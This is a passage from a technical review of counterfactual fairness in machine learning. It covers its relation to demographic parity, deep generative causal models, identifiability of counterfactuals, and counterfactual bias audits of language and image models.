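"Only demographic parity" describes what the analyst can guarantee, and the predictor may be fairer than that. When the cutoff is 0.1, changing an applicant's group moves the prediction by only 0.1, so the school's predictor is nearly fair. But the school can't learn this from its applicants' records, which look equally consistent with the model in every row of the table.

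### Is counterfactual fairness basically demographic parity?

A few months after Fawkes and colleagues, Rosenblatt and Witter independently proved that counterfactual fairness implies parity. Some papers still repeat their wider claim that the two criteria are basically equivalent. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), for instance, treats the equivalence as established and criticizes counterfactual fairness for the defects of parity. Silva holds that neither criterion implies the other, even approximately.

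Rosenblatt and Witter's proof that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity requires the latent variables to be independent of the protected attribute. They defend this assumption on moral grounds, since otherwise a person's inherent worthiness would depend on race, gender or age. But the proof needs independence among the people in the data, and selection can make the variables dependent there even if they are independent in the population. For example, with a selection cutoff of 2, the latent variable U averages 3 among applicants from group 0 and 2 among applicants from group 1, although it has the same distribution in both groups at large.

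Rosenblatt and Witter are therefore right about this direction if ignorability holds in the data and the criterion forbids every effect of A. In each of Silva's counterexamples, one of these conditions fails. A hidden common cause may link A to U, the predictor may use an earlier variable such as the mother's race, or the criterion may permit some causal paths, such as the one through choice of department at Berkeley.

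Silva also disputes the claim by Fawkes and colleagues that counterfactual fairness explicitly requires the protected attribute A to have no unprotected causes. The original paper said only that one should typically expect the causes of a protected attribute to be protected too, and he takes responsibility for the confusing wording. This corrects their account of the definition, but their criticism still applies to the models that people fit.

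Rosenblatt and Witter's own experiment is evidence against one of those models. They divided the law school data into four groups by race and sex and used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether some groups tend to rank higher than others. For a predictor built on inferred knowledge, the p-value was 0.95, so the test found no difference. For a predictor built on the residuals of grades and test scores, as in Fair Add, the p-value was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Silva points out that errors independent of race and sex would have given parity, so this result counts against the additive model, not the definition of counterfactual fairness. The pass for inferred knowledge is only weak evidence for the other model, because that model assumes from the start that knowledge is equally distributed.

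Rosenblatt and Witter accept that parity is not enough for counterfactual fairness once somebody has specified both the predictor and the causal model. Their theorem is correct under its assumptions, which let them "build a causal model of our choice", but such a model need not describe real applicants. Silva's main counterexample is the case with the unknown correlation ρ.

Silva also gives conditions under which the implication holds, and these are mainly causal assumptions. Suppose X = A + U, with U independent of A, and consider only predictors linear in X and A. A predictor that satisfies parity must then be a multiple of X − A, plus a constant, and such a predictor is fair.

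The same reasoning extends beyond linear predictors. Suppose that scores are continuous, that the prediction rises with the score within each group, and that everyone would keep the same percentile among the people in the data if their group changed (a form of rank preservation). Parity then gives people at the same percentile the same prediction, whichever group they are in. Changing a person's group would therefore not change their prediction, because their percentile would stay the same.

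One of the simple methods that Rosenblatt and Witter recommend takes an ordinary prediction, finds its percentile within the person's group, and replaces it with the value at that percentile in the whole population. On the law school data its error was 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the predictor based on inferred knowledge. The method is counterfactually fair if people would keep their percentiles. The applicant with the disability would have moved from the 39th percentile to the 78th, so the method would be unfair to her.

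### Other group criteria

Selection may make a different group criterion the relevant one. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, prove that counterfactual fairness can coincide with any of three criteria, depending on how bias enters the data:

- If A affects how accurately the outcome is recorded, the matching criterion is demographic parity.
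- If selection depends on A and on the outcome, it is equalized odds, which requires equal prediction rates among people with the same actual outcome.
- If selection depends on A and on the predictors, it is calibration, which requires equal outcome rates among people who received the same prediction.

They illustrated this on the Adult data with a simulated protected attribute and biases they introduced themselves. The table shows how far their counterfactually fair predictor was from satisfying each criterion, where 0 means it satisfied the criterion exactly.

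| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording of the outcome | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

Under both kinds of selection, the fair predictor missed parity by 13 or 14 percentage points, as one would expect from Corollary 7.

The theorem has demanding conditions, however. One is that A has no effect on the outcome, which rules out the law school model, where race and sex affect first-year grades. Another is faithfulness, which excludes predictors like X − A, whose dependence on A cancels out. Anthis and Veitch suggest enforcing the matching group criterion to achieve counterfactual fairness. But an algorithm trained to satisfy a group criterion may do so through such a cancellation, and the theorem doesn't apply to the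 resulting predictor.

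## Do deep generative models make the counterfactuals more trustworthy?

The fitted models discussed so far use simple equations, such as X = A + U, and this simplicity causes some of their errors. For example, if discrimination lowers every score by the same percentage rather than the same amount, an additive model gets the counterfactuals wrong. Researchers have therefore replaced the equations with neural networks, which can learn almost any relationship between variables.

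*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) sets out a general method. The analyst still draws the causal graph and assumes no unmeasured confounding. A generative model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data, then learns the equation for each variable, with the noise serving as U. Abduction requires inferring a person's noise from their record, which the paper does with two kinds of network.

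### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible function from noise to data. A very simple flow for the test score is

$$X = \mu_A + \sigma_A U,$$

where U is standard normal and the network learns a center μ and a scale σ for each group. Larger flows chain many invertible steps together, which lets them bend a normal distribution into almost any other. Training looks for the parameters that make the observed scores most probable. For a score x from group a, the log of the probability density is

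$$\log p(x \mid a) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}\right)^2 - \log|\sigma_a| + \text{constant}.$$

Abduction inverts the function to get U = (x − μₐ)/σₐ. In the law school example, a well-trained flow has centers μ₀ = 0 and μ₁ = 1 and scales σ₀ = σ₁ = 1. The applicant with A = 0 and X = 1.2 therefore has U = 1.2 and a counterfactual score of 2.2, as in the additive model.

The flow does better when the groups differ in spread. Suppose scores in group 1 have a standard deviation of 2. An additive model that shifts everyone by the gap between the averages still gives her 2.2, while the flow gives her 1 + 2 × 1.2 = 3.4. She was at the 88th percentile of group 0, and 3.4 is the 88th percentile of group 1, so the flow's answer is correct if people keep their percentiles.

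### Variational autoencoders

A flow needs as many noise variables as there are features, which becomes expensive for large records. A variational autoencoder summarizes the record with a smaller set of latent variables, Z. Its decoder computes the features from Z and A and adds noise, E, for whatever Z leaves unexplained. Its encoder takes a record and returns a distribution q over the values of Z that could have produced it. Training maximizes a lower bound on the log-probability of the data:

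$$\log p(x \mid a) \ \ge\ E_q[\log p(x \mid Z, a)] - \text{KL}\big(q(Z \mid x, a)\,\|\,p(Z)\big)$$

The first term is high when the decoder can reproduce the record from the encoder's values of Z. The KL term measures how much the distribution of those values differs from the one the model assumes for Z, usually a standard normal.

Suppose that the trained decoder for the test score is

$$X = A + \sqrt{r}\,Z + \sqrt{1-r}\,E,$$

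where Z and E are independent and standard normal, and r is the share of the variation within a group that comes from Z. Pawlowski and colleagues treat both Z and E as belonging to the person. Holding both fixed gives the applicant a counterfactual score of 2.2, whatever r is.

Several fairness methods hold only the latent variables fixed and let the decoder generate new features. The applicant's counterfactual score then has mean 1 + 1.2r and variance 1 − r². These are the values from the earlier example, with r replacing ρ, the correlation between an applicant's standing in one group and her standing in the other. At r = 0.8, her score would have mean 1.96 and standard deviation 0.6.

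Choosing r therefore amounts to choosing ρ. The data can't determine r, because the variance of scores in each group is r + (1 − r) = 1 for every r. With several features, the correlations between them provide some information about r, because the model attributes what the features share to Z. But the modeler still assumes that a person in another group would keep the shared part and not the rest.

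### Fairness methods for tabular records

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019), Pfohl, Duan and colleagues applied an autoencoder to the records of 129,633 adult inpatients at Stanford. They predicted who would stay for at least seven days and who would die in the hospital, treating race or ethnicity, sex and age in turn as the protected attribute. They used a weaker form of counterfactual fairness that requires a patient's prediction to be the same had they belonged to another group only if their outcome would also have been the same.

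In the causal model, the protected attribute and a set of latent variables produce the outcome and the 368,117 recorded features. The latent variables have a standard normal distribution, and a penalty during training pushes them to be independent of the attribute. The autoencoder generates a version of each patient's record for every other group. A second penalty discourages the predictor from making different predictions for the actual and generated records.

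The table shows the results for race. Unfairness is the average squared gap in log-odds between the two predictions, and AUC is the area under the ROC curve.

| Predictor | AUC, long stay | Unfairness, long stay | AUC, death | Unfairness, death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.851 | not reported | 0.893 | not reported |
| Fairness penalty 0 | 0.843 | 0.0237 | 0.859 | 0.0929 |
| Fairness penalty 10 | 0.843 | 0.00002 | 0.800 | 0.000001 |

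For long stays, unfairness fell by a factor of almost 1,000 with no further loss of accuracy. But the true counterfactuals were unknown, and the same autoencoder generated the records for both training and testing. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their model may differ arbitrarily from the true process while producing the same observed data, so a predictor that passes the test "may in truth be unfair with respect to the true data generating process".

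The independence assumption also looks doubtful for these patients. It implies that inpatients aged 18 to 29 and those aged 65 to 89 are alike in everything except the effects of age. An 80-year-old in the hospital after a minor fall would probably not have been there at 25.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder*, relax this assumption. They object that forcing all the latent variables to be independent of A also removes information that is merely correlated with A. Their model, DCEVAE, has two sets of latent variables. One set, which must be independent of A, produces the features that A affects. The other set, which may be correlated with A, produces the remaining features. The analyst doesn't need a complete graph but must sort the features into these two kinds.

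There is a proof that recovering the joint distribution of the latent and observed variables is enough to recover the counterfactual effect. That is a demanding condition, because nobody observes the latent variables. The proof also infers them from the person's actual features and the new value of A, whereas abduction should use her actual value of A.

They tested DCEVAE on the Adult income data, with sex as A. In the data, the effect of sex on the probability of a high income was 0.194. DCEVAE estimated 0.183, while a model of the kind Pfohl and colleagues used estimated 0.148. Within four subgroups defined by race and native country, DCEVAE's estimates were off by about 0.02 on average. These results are good, but they concern averages over people who share characteristics that A does not affect. In the test score example, such averages are the same at every ρ, so a model could match them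 exactly and still be wrong about nearly every individual.

Other autoencoder methods change how the model separates the latent variables from A. *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness* (Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, 2020) trains a second network against the first, a method that also works for continuous attributes. *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (2022) adds constraints from a graph based on domain knowledge.

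Ma and colleagues avoid latent variables in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* by using a generative adversarial network, which consists of two competing networks. The generator takes a person's record and produces the features she would have in each group. The discriminator is trained to distinguish her actual features from the generated ones. A predictor is then trained on the actual records, with a penalty for changing its output when given the generated features.

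Their guarantee covers a single feature that A affects. It assumes no unmeasured confounding given the recorded background factors, and that the feature always rises, or always falls, with one noise variable. They prove that the generator then converges to one of two answers, in which the person either keeps her percentile or moves to the mirror-image percentile. For the law school applicant, these are 2.2 (ρ = 1) and −0.2 (ρ = −1). They note that the two answers are close when the feature varies little within a group, but test scores usually vary a good deal.

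To be safe, they train ten generators and penalize the predictor for the worst result. The ten may not include both answers. If they do, the penalty pushes the predictor to treat the best and worst applicants alike. An applicant from group 0 with score x would have either 1 + x or 1 − x in group 1, and a group 0 applicant with score −x has the same two possibilities, so a predictor that is exactly fair under both answers must give both applicants the same prediction.

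In this case, the tests did include known counterfactuals, because the paper used 101,570 law school records simulated from equations written for it, with sex as the protected attribute. Its method achieved the best balance of accuracy and fairness on these records, by up to about 30%. On the real Adult data, the paper had to measure fairness with its own generated counterfactuals. On data about criminal defendants, it compared its predictor with COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, the share wrongly rated high-risk fell from 42.0% with COMPAS to 35.2% with the new predictor. That is a worthwhile change, but a group statistic doesn't show what any defendant's prediction would have been if he were of another race.

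### Why a good fit is not evidence

All these networks learn by matching the observed data. A flow maximizes the probability of the records, an autoencoder maximizes a lower bound on that probability, and a generator is trained to make its output indistinguishable from real features. None of these objectives contains a term for the error in a person's counterfactual, because the true counterfactual is never observed.

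In the formula for the flow, the scale σ appears only as a square or an absolute value. Changing σ₁ from 1 to −1 therefore leaves the probability of every score unchanged, but it moves the applicant's counterfactual score from 2.2 to −0.2. Flows usually keep σ positive, so in practice the choice between ρ = 1 and ρ = −1 comes from a software convention.

Pawlowski and colleagues tested three models in an experiment where the true counterfactuals were known. They altered images of handwritten digits so that thicker strokes were also brighter, then used each model to predict what each image would look like with thicker strokes. The table gives each model's average error per pixel and a lower bound on the log-probability of the data (higher is better).

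| Model | Fit to the data | Counterfactual error |
|---|---|---|
| No causal arrows | −5,925 | 41.6 |
| No arrow from thickness to brightness | −5,527 | 31.8 |
| Correct graph | −5,693 | 17.6 |

The model without the arrow from thickness to brightness fitted better overall, but its counterfactual error was almost twice that of the correct model. The fit figures are only lower bounds, so the true ranking by fit could differ. An analyst could have caught this mistake by checking the brightness equation separately, where the correct model fitted better, but no such check exists for the sign of σ.

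Flexible networks raise the question of whether counterfactuals are uniquely defined, and black-box components may make this worse. *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey of the field by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), notes that untestable assumptions also make it difficult to measure progress.

### When does a learned model have only one answer?

*Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) examines deep structural causal models under favorable conditions, with the correct graph, no unmeasured confounding and unlimited data. It begins with a variable Y whose one cause, T, is a fair coin toss. The noise U is uniform between 0 and 1. The two models below agree when T = 1 and differ when T = 0.

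| | T = 1 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | Y = U | Y = U − 1 |
| Second model | Y = U | Y = −U |

When T = 0, Y is uniformly distributed between −1 and 0 in both models, so a network that fits the data may have learned either of them. A person with T = 0 and Y = −0.2 has a U of 0.8 in the first model and 0.2 in the second, so with T = 1 her Y would have been 0.8 under the first model and 0.2 under the second.

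They then prove that the counterfactuals are identifiable under three conditions:

- Y is a single number with a smooth, strictly increasing cumulative distribution.
- One noise variable produces Y.
- The equation for Y is smooth and strictly increasing in that noise for every value of T, or strictly decreasing for every value.

They credit the result to earlier work by Lu and colleagues and give a new proof. The result holds because an increasing function preserves order. If a person's noise is at the 80th percentile, her Y is at the 80th percentile too, whatever T is. The data determine the distribution of Y for each T, and therefore the value at that percentile. The second model breaks the third condition because Y rises with U when T = 1 and falls with U when T = 0. Additive models are a special case in which the condition holds.

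The theorem no longer applies with two or more noise variables. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman give a general counterexample based on rotation. Two independent standard normal variables form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation. Rotating the true model's noise for one group only therefore produces a different model that generates identical data.

Suppose a school records grades, G = A + U₁, and test scores, L = A + U₂. An applicant from group 0 has grades of 1.2 and a test score of 0. In group 1, she would have had grades of 2.2 and a test score of 1. Under a rival model that rotates group 1's noise (U₁, U₂) by a quarter turn, she would have had grades of 1 and a test score of 2.2, so her talent for coursework would have become a talent for tests. The predictor G − A gives her 1.2 in group 0. In group 1, it would give her 1.2 under the first model and 0 under the rival.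 If the rival model rotates the noise by an angle θ, the mean squared change in the prediction over all applicants is 2(1 − cos θ), so cos θ plays the same role as ρ.

This counterexample applies to the autoencoders of Pfohl and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues, because rotating their latent variables leaves the distribution of those variables unchanged. A flexible decoder can compensate for a rotation of one group's latent variables and fit the data just as well.

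### Searching for a rival model

Working out a proof for every new set of assumptions is laborious, and a small error in the counterfactuals may be tolerable. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman therefore propose to estimate the worst-case error by searching for a rival:

1. Train a first model in the usual way, building in whatever the analyst is willing to assume, such as an increasing equation.
2. Train a second model under the same assumptions. It should fit the data as well as the first but disagree with it about the counterfactuals as much as possible.
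3. Repeat the second step, asking for more disagreement each time, until the fit gets worse.

The largest disagreement reached before that point is the estimated worst-case error. In practice the second model minimizes

$$L_{\text{fit}} + (D - c)^2,$$

where L_fit is the usual training loss, D is the disagreement and c is the amount of disagreement requested. D is the mean squared difference between the two models' counterfactuals. The authors scale it by the mean squared difference between counterfactual and actual values. A D of 1 therefore means that the models differ from each other as much as counterfactuals typically differ from what actually happened.

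They tried this on two cases. The first was the brightness equation from the digit experiment, where brightness rises with a single noise variable, so their theorem applies. The fit began to worsen as soon as they required any disagreement, which suggests that no rival exists. In the second case, a randomly initialized neural network turned two noise variables into two observed ones. The fit stayed good until D reached about 1. A model of this process could therefore fit well and still make errors as large as the changes it was meant to predict.

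The search seems more useful for exposing a bad model than for certifying a good one. If it finds a rival, the analyst knows that the data don't settle the counterfactuals. If it finds none, the optimizer may have missed one. The result also depends on the assumptions built into both models. In the first case, the flow already had the correct form of the equation. If a school searched only among flows with positive σ, it would find no disagreement about its applicants' scores even if the true ρ were −1. Allowing negative σ would reveal a rival that gives scores of 1 − U where the first model gives 1 + U, so D would be 4 for applicants moved from group 0 to group 1.

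D is a worst case over the choice of model but an average over people, so some individuals could fare worse. For a fairness verdict, one would also want to measure disagreement in the prediction rather than the features, since a predictor may ignore the features on which the models disagree.

### Assumptions that restore a single answer

Rank preservation, the assumption that people keep their percentile when the attribute changes, is the most common way to get a unique counterfactual. *Potential Outcome Rankings for Counterfactual Decision Making* (2025) traces its use for this purpose to a 1997 paper by the economists Heckman, Smith and Clements. If Fₐ(x) is the share of group a that scores at most x, the counterfactual score is

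$$x' = F_{a'}^{-1}\big(F_a(x)\big).$$

The answer depends on the analyst's assumption that each person would keep the same rank in the other distribution. The data don't establish this, but the answer looks like a finding because the calculation needs only the two observed distributions.

An example that Kim and colleagues use for another purpose shows how rank preservation can fail. A woman went to a women-only school, so changing her sex means changing her school too. Suppose the school raised her test score by 5 points compared with the mixed school she would otherwise have attended, and she scored 70. Another woman, from a mixed school, also scored 70. If sex had no other effect on their scores, the first would have scored 65 as a man and the second 70. Rank preservation gives both women the same counterfactual score because they have the same percentile, so it must be wrong about at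 least one of them.

*Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025) weakens the assumption by comparing people only with others who share their recorded background characteristics. If the records show which towns had a women-only school, this may separate the two women. The paper proves that its condition is strictly weaker than the usual pair of assumptions, that a person keeps exactly the same noise and that the equation is monotonic. It still assumes that each person's rank among similar people would stay the same, and a school can't record everything that affects men and women differently.

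Many recent theorems replace or extend rank preservation. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) sorts earlier results into those that restrict the causal graph and those that restrict the equations. In the test score example, the graph is a single arrow that everyone agrees on, so only a restriction on the equations can help identify the counterfactuals.

One such restriction is invertibility, meaning that a record and a group together determine the noise. *The Causal Round Trip* (2025) states an identifiability theorem for invertible equations whose noise is independent of the causes. These two properties can't be enough, since both of the coin-toss models above have them but give different answers. The paper also argues that a trained network tends to learn the simplest map that explains the data. Even if it does, the process that produced an applicant's test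 score need not be the simplest one that fits.

For records with several features, optimal transport can take the place of percentiles. An optimal transport map turns one group's distribution into the other's while moving people as short a distance as possible, usually measured by the average squared distance. For a single feature, this map preserves percentiles. In the example with grades and test scores, the optimal map adds 1 to both, for an average squared distance of 2. The quarter turn is not optimal because its average squared distance is 6. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) gives conditions under which flow matching, a method of training flows, leads to a unique map of this kind. The map is unique because the analyst has required the shortest one, but there is no obvious reason why discrimination should alter people's records as little as possible.

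*CAFE* (2026) accounts for uncertainty about the causal graph. It proves that, within a given class of models, each graph leads to exactly one counterfactual for each person, so any spread in its answers comes from uncertainty about the graph. The proof's conditions include finite averages and continuous equations. With a two-valued attribute, the models for ρ = 1 and ρ = −1 both meet those two conditions, so the class must exclude one of them some other way. An analyst who is sure of the graph would then get a single score for the applicant, with no sign that ρ was uncertain.

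*Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) shows how much the assumption matters. It identifies a person's unobserved outcome by assuming comonotonicity, a weaker condition than rank preservation. Comonotonicity means that outcomes in the two situations rise and fall together across the population. The paper also proves that the unobserved outcome is identified under the opposite condition, in which one outcome rises as the other falls. For the applicant who scored 1.2, the same data give a unique answer under each assumption, 2.2 under the first and −0.2 under the second.

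The first assumption is far more believable and may often be close to the truth, but exact rank preservation is still a strong claim. Fairness papers now routinely make assumptions of similar strength. In *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026) prove that their method gives a person the same set of likely outcomes whatever her group, assuming that the equations are invertible and the noise is independent of A. They call the independence assumption standard in the field and invertibility commonly used, though they acknowledge that invertibility may seem a strong assumption.

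### Generators that describe a whole population

Some recent generators of "counterfactuals" are designed for an easier problem. *DoubleGen* (Luedtke and Fukumizu, 2025) gives the example of a policymaker who wants to see what medical records would look like if every patient received a new treatment. Doctors have given it mainly to sicker patients, so a generator trained only on treated patients would make the results look too bad. DoubleGen corrects for this with two auxiliary models, one for predicting who gets the treatment and one for predicting the outcomes under it. It removes the bias from confounding if either model is correct.

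The method assumes that the recorded characteristics account for all confounding and that every kind of patient has some chance of treatment. It does not need rank preservation or invertibility, because it does not match a treated record with the same patient's untreated one. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (Kim, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to treatments with many possible values, such as doses, and also targets the distribution of outcomes in a population.

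In the test score example, such a generator would produce the scores that applicants would have if everyone belonged to group 1. These scores would follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1 at every ρ. A school could use them to test for fairness on average, but they aren't matched to individual applicants, so the school couldn't tell what the applicant who scored 1.2 would have received.

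## What changes when a language or image model writes the counterfactual?

The neural models in the last section at least start from a causal graph, though the data may not identify their counterfactuals. Many audits of language and image models use no graph. The auditor changes the name or pronouns in a text, or the face in a photograph, and checks whether the system under test gives the same answer.

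For text, the practice comes from correspondence audits, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ in little more than a name. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) applies it to language models that score CVs. The study adds one sign of a trait such as ethnicity to a CV, either in a line at the top or through the name, and has the model score the CV again with everything else unchanged. Writing matched CVs by hand takes a lot of work, so *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) generates them automatically, which lets a company repeat the audit whenever it retrains its system. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) is an early example for images of faces, which it edits with a generative adversarial network.

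### Two different questions

These audits test whether a system reacts to a marker of identity, not whether it would have treated the person the same way if she had belonged to another group. Belonging to that group might also have changed her schooling, her work history and the rest of her record. A name swap is the earlier shortcut of switching A and keeping X, except that it changes a name instead of the entry for A. Neither passing nor failing such a test therefore shows whether the system is counterfactually fair.

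Testing whether a system reacts to a marker is still worthwhile. A system that scores a CV lower because of the name on it is discriminating, and the auditor can detect this without a causal model.

### One CV, three counterfactuals

Suppose Laura Webb, a 38-year-old white woman, applies for a marketing job. She has a bachelor's degree and eight years of experience, and she belongs to a network called Women in Marketing. What would her CV have looked like if she had been a man?

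A causal calculation needs equations. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, provide some for CVs, in which sex affects an applicant's quality only through education and what follows from it. Two of them are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{education} &= \text{round}\big(0.4\,(\text{sex} + \text{race} + \text{age}) + U_E\big)\\
\text{experience} &= \text{round}\big(0.5\,\text{age} + 0.3\,\text{education} + U_W\big)
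\end{aligned}
$$

Sex is 0 for women and 1 for men. Laura's race has the code 2 and her age band the code 1. For education, 1 means a bachelor's degree and 2 a master's. For experience, 1 means 6 to 10 years and 2 means 11 to 25. (The authors don't intend the equations to mirror the real world.)

Let Laura's background variables be U_E = 0.2 and U_W = 0.5. Her education is then 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, which rounds to 1. If she were a man, her education would be 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8, which rounds to 2. Her experience would rise from 1.3 to 1.6, so it would also round to 2 instead of 1.

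| | Original | Name swap | A possible rewrite by a language model | Causal calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Laura Webb | Mark Webb | Mark Webb | Mark Webb |
| Degree | Bachelor's | Bachelor's | Bachelor's | Master's |
| Experience | 8 years | 8 years | 8 years, some of them leading a team | At least 11 years |
| Network | Women in Marketing | Women in Marketing | Marketing Leaders | No equation |

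A screening system that adds the codes for education and experience gives both the original CV and the name-swapped CV a score of 2, so it passes the name-swap test. It gives the CV from the causal calculation a 4, so it isn't counterfactually fair under these equations. If a system gives the rewritten CV a higher score, the auditor can't tell whether the man's name or the team he led raised the score.

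The calculation also used values of U that a real employer would not know. Because of the rounding, Laura's bachelor's degree shows only that her U_E lies between −0.7 and 0.3. If it is below −0.1, she would have had a bachelor's degree as a man too. Toker and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they generate the applicants themselves and record every U.

### How good are a language model's rewrites?

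The invented detail about leading a team resembles one in a published pair of CVs. Toker and colleagues generate CVs by giving GPT-4o the calculated attributes, along with a template and a persona that stay the same in both versions. In this pair, they change only the applicant's socioeconomic background, from low to medium, but only the second CV mentions leading teams and increasing client engagement. They count the pair as a true counterfactual because GPT-4o is part of the process they defined, but the additions confuse the comparison for an auditor.

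They then had another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rewrite the original texts to estimate the effect of a change, and compared the resulting shift in various classifiers' outputs with the shift produced by their reference pairs. Across three datasets, the rewrites had an average error of 0.55, where 0 is perfect. The error was 0.34 when they instead searched a set of existing texts for similar ones with the desired attribute, using a model trained on the task to judge similarity.

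Better causal instructions didn't help much. On the CV data, Gemini's error was 0.54 when the prompt told it to hold every other attribute fixed, and 0.57 when the prompt specified which attributes to hold fixed and which might change as a result. The paper calls the second prompt the best, but the first prompt did better on both measures in the paper's table.

Language models had done well on an older benchmark in which people wrote the reference texts. Toker and colleagues explain that people and language models both edit as little as possible, so agreement between them shows only that the model imitates human editing. A minimal edit leaves a person's degree unchanged unless the editor thinks to change it.

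### Separating the name from the record

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) object that inserting an identity into an existing résumé breaks the realistic links between a person's attributes. They generated 60,884 résumés whose combinations of gender, race, age, state, education and experience follow US population statistics. They had language and vision models score the résumés, then split the average effect of gender or race into a part through education and experience, a part through name and address, and a remaining direct effect.

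In 6 of 120 cases, the direct and indirect effects had opposite signs and left a total effect near zero. In 49 of the 80 cases where nothing in the résumé stated or showed the applicant's group, the direct effect was not zero. The paper concludes that the models inferred the group from other details and used it. But a model that sees only a résumé can react to gender only through something in the résumé. Because the analysis merges variables with many values into broader categories, the "direct" effect may partly reflect reactions to particular first names. The results are also averages, so they can't show what would have happened to any one applicant.

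### A framework for transformers

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, used generated counterfactuals to reduce unfairness inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. They tested the framework on TabPFN, a 12-layer transformer for tabular data, with race as the protected attribute. One task was to predict urinary tract infections in young children and the other was to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data. The framework has four stages:

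1. **Generate pairs.** One set of pairs switches race and keeps everything else. For the other set, Llama 3, a small language model, receives a person's record and returns the record it thinks the person would have had with a different race. The prompt tells it to change only features that race could plausibly affect and to avoid stereotypes. As a filter, an algorithm called LiNGAM estimates from the data which features cause which, and the authors discard any of Llama's counterfactuals that violate these estimated links.
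2. **Locate.** The authors measure unfairness as the average absolute difference between the predicted probabilities for the actual and counterfactual records. They disable one layer at a time and see how much the unfairness falls.
3. **Decompose.** They split the effect of changing race into a direct and an indirect part.
4. **Steer.** They compute how the chosen layer's internal values differ between actual and counterfactual records, and shift those values to offset the difference.

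The filter rejected about 32% of Llama's counterfactuals for the infection data and 23% for COMPAS. Layer 10 influenced unfairness the most, but disabling it removed only 1.6% of the total. The table shows how steering at that layer changed unfairness and accuracy. Asterisks mark accuracy changes that were not statistically significant.

| Source of the steering direction | Unfairness, infections | Accuracy, infections | Unfairness, COMPAS | Accuracy, COMPAS |
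|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections, race switched | −0.154 | −0.055 | −0.089 | −0.043 |
| COMPAS, race switched | −0.125 | −0.010* | +0.165 | −0.025* |
| Infections, Llama | −0.021 | 0 | −0.018 | −0.020 |
| COMPAS, Llama | −0.088 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.006* |

Unfairness fell in seven of the eight cases, often on a task that had not been used to compute the direction. In the eighth case it rose sharply, and the authors suspect this happened because the switched records left features correlated with race unchanged.

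Anderson and colleagues also report that the improvement came mainly from the direct effect of race, not from effects through correlated features. Their formulas don't support that reading, because they count any effect that bypasses the chosen layer of the network as direct, and both the entry for race and the correlated features can influence the prediction that way. It remains unclear whether steering did more than weaken the model's response to the entry for race.

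The abstract says the framework needs no prior causal model, but the paper also says the framework's effectiveness depends on the assumed causal model that generates the counterfactuals. That model is now implicit in Llama, where nobody can read its equations. The filter checks Llama's answers only against another fitted model, which assumes linear effects and no hidden common causes. The paper acknowledges that effects estimated from such samples are "approximations that move closer to the causal truth rather than recovering it exactly". The experiments had no true counterfactuals to compare with, so even the claim that the estimates move closer is untested.

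### Adding noise to the counterfactuals

Guldogan and colleagues tested how much inaccurate counterfactuals matter for their conformal prediction method, which gives each person a set of likely outcomes. They measured the disparity between a person's actual and counterfactual sets, from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common. The disparity was 0 with the counterfactuals they treated as correct. They then added random noise. The table compares ordinary conformal prediction, which makes no correction, with the version of their method that averages over groups.

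| Data | Uncorrected | Corrected, noisy counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, numerical outcome | 0.713 | 0.118 |
| Simulated, ten classes | 0.642 | 0.259 |
| Law school grades | 0.405 | 0.029 |
| Professions from biographies | 0.199 | 0.109 |

The correction still helped everywhere, though it removed less than half of the disparity on the biographies. The counterfactual for a biography is a list of numbers rather than a readable text. The method converts the biography into a list of numbers, splits that list into a part aligned with gender and a part independent of it, and flips only the first part. If gender had affected a woman's career, the flipped version would mostly keep the career she actually had.

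The noise was also a mild error because it was random and averaged to zero, whereas a wrong causal model can push everyone's counterfactual in the same direction. If the law school model overstates the effect of race by half a point, every student's counterfactual score is half a point off, and averaging over students doesn't remove the error. The experiment therefore supports robustness to imprecise estimates of U, but not to wrong equations. For the law school data, even the "correct" counterfactuals came from a model fitted with LiNGAM.

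### Edited faces

An image editor can change more than the auditor requested. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, used a diffusion model to change the apparent sex of people in two sets of photographs. The editor tended to remove makeup when it altered feminine features. The researchers kept only the edits that at least three of five annotators judged correct, which left 230 of 720 in one set and 144 of 632 in the other.

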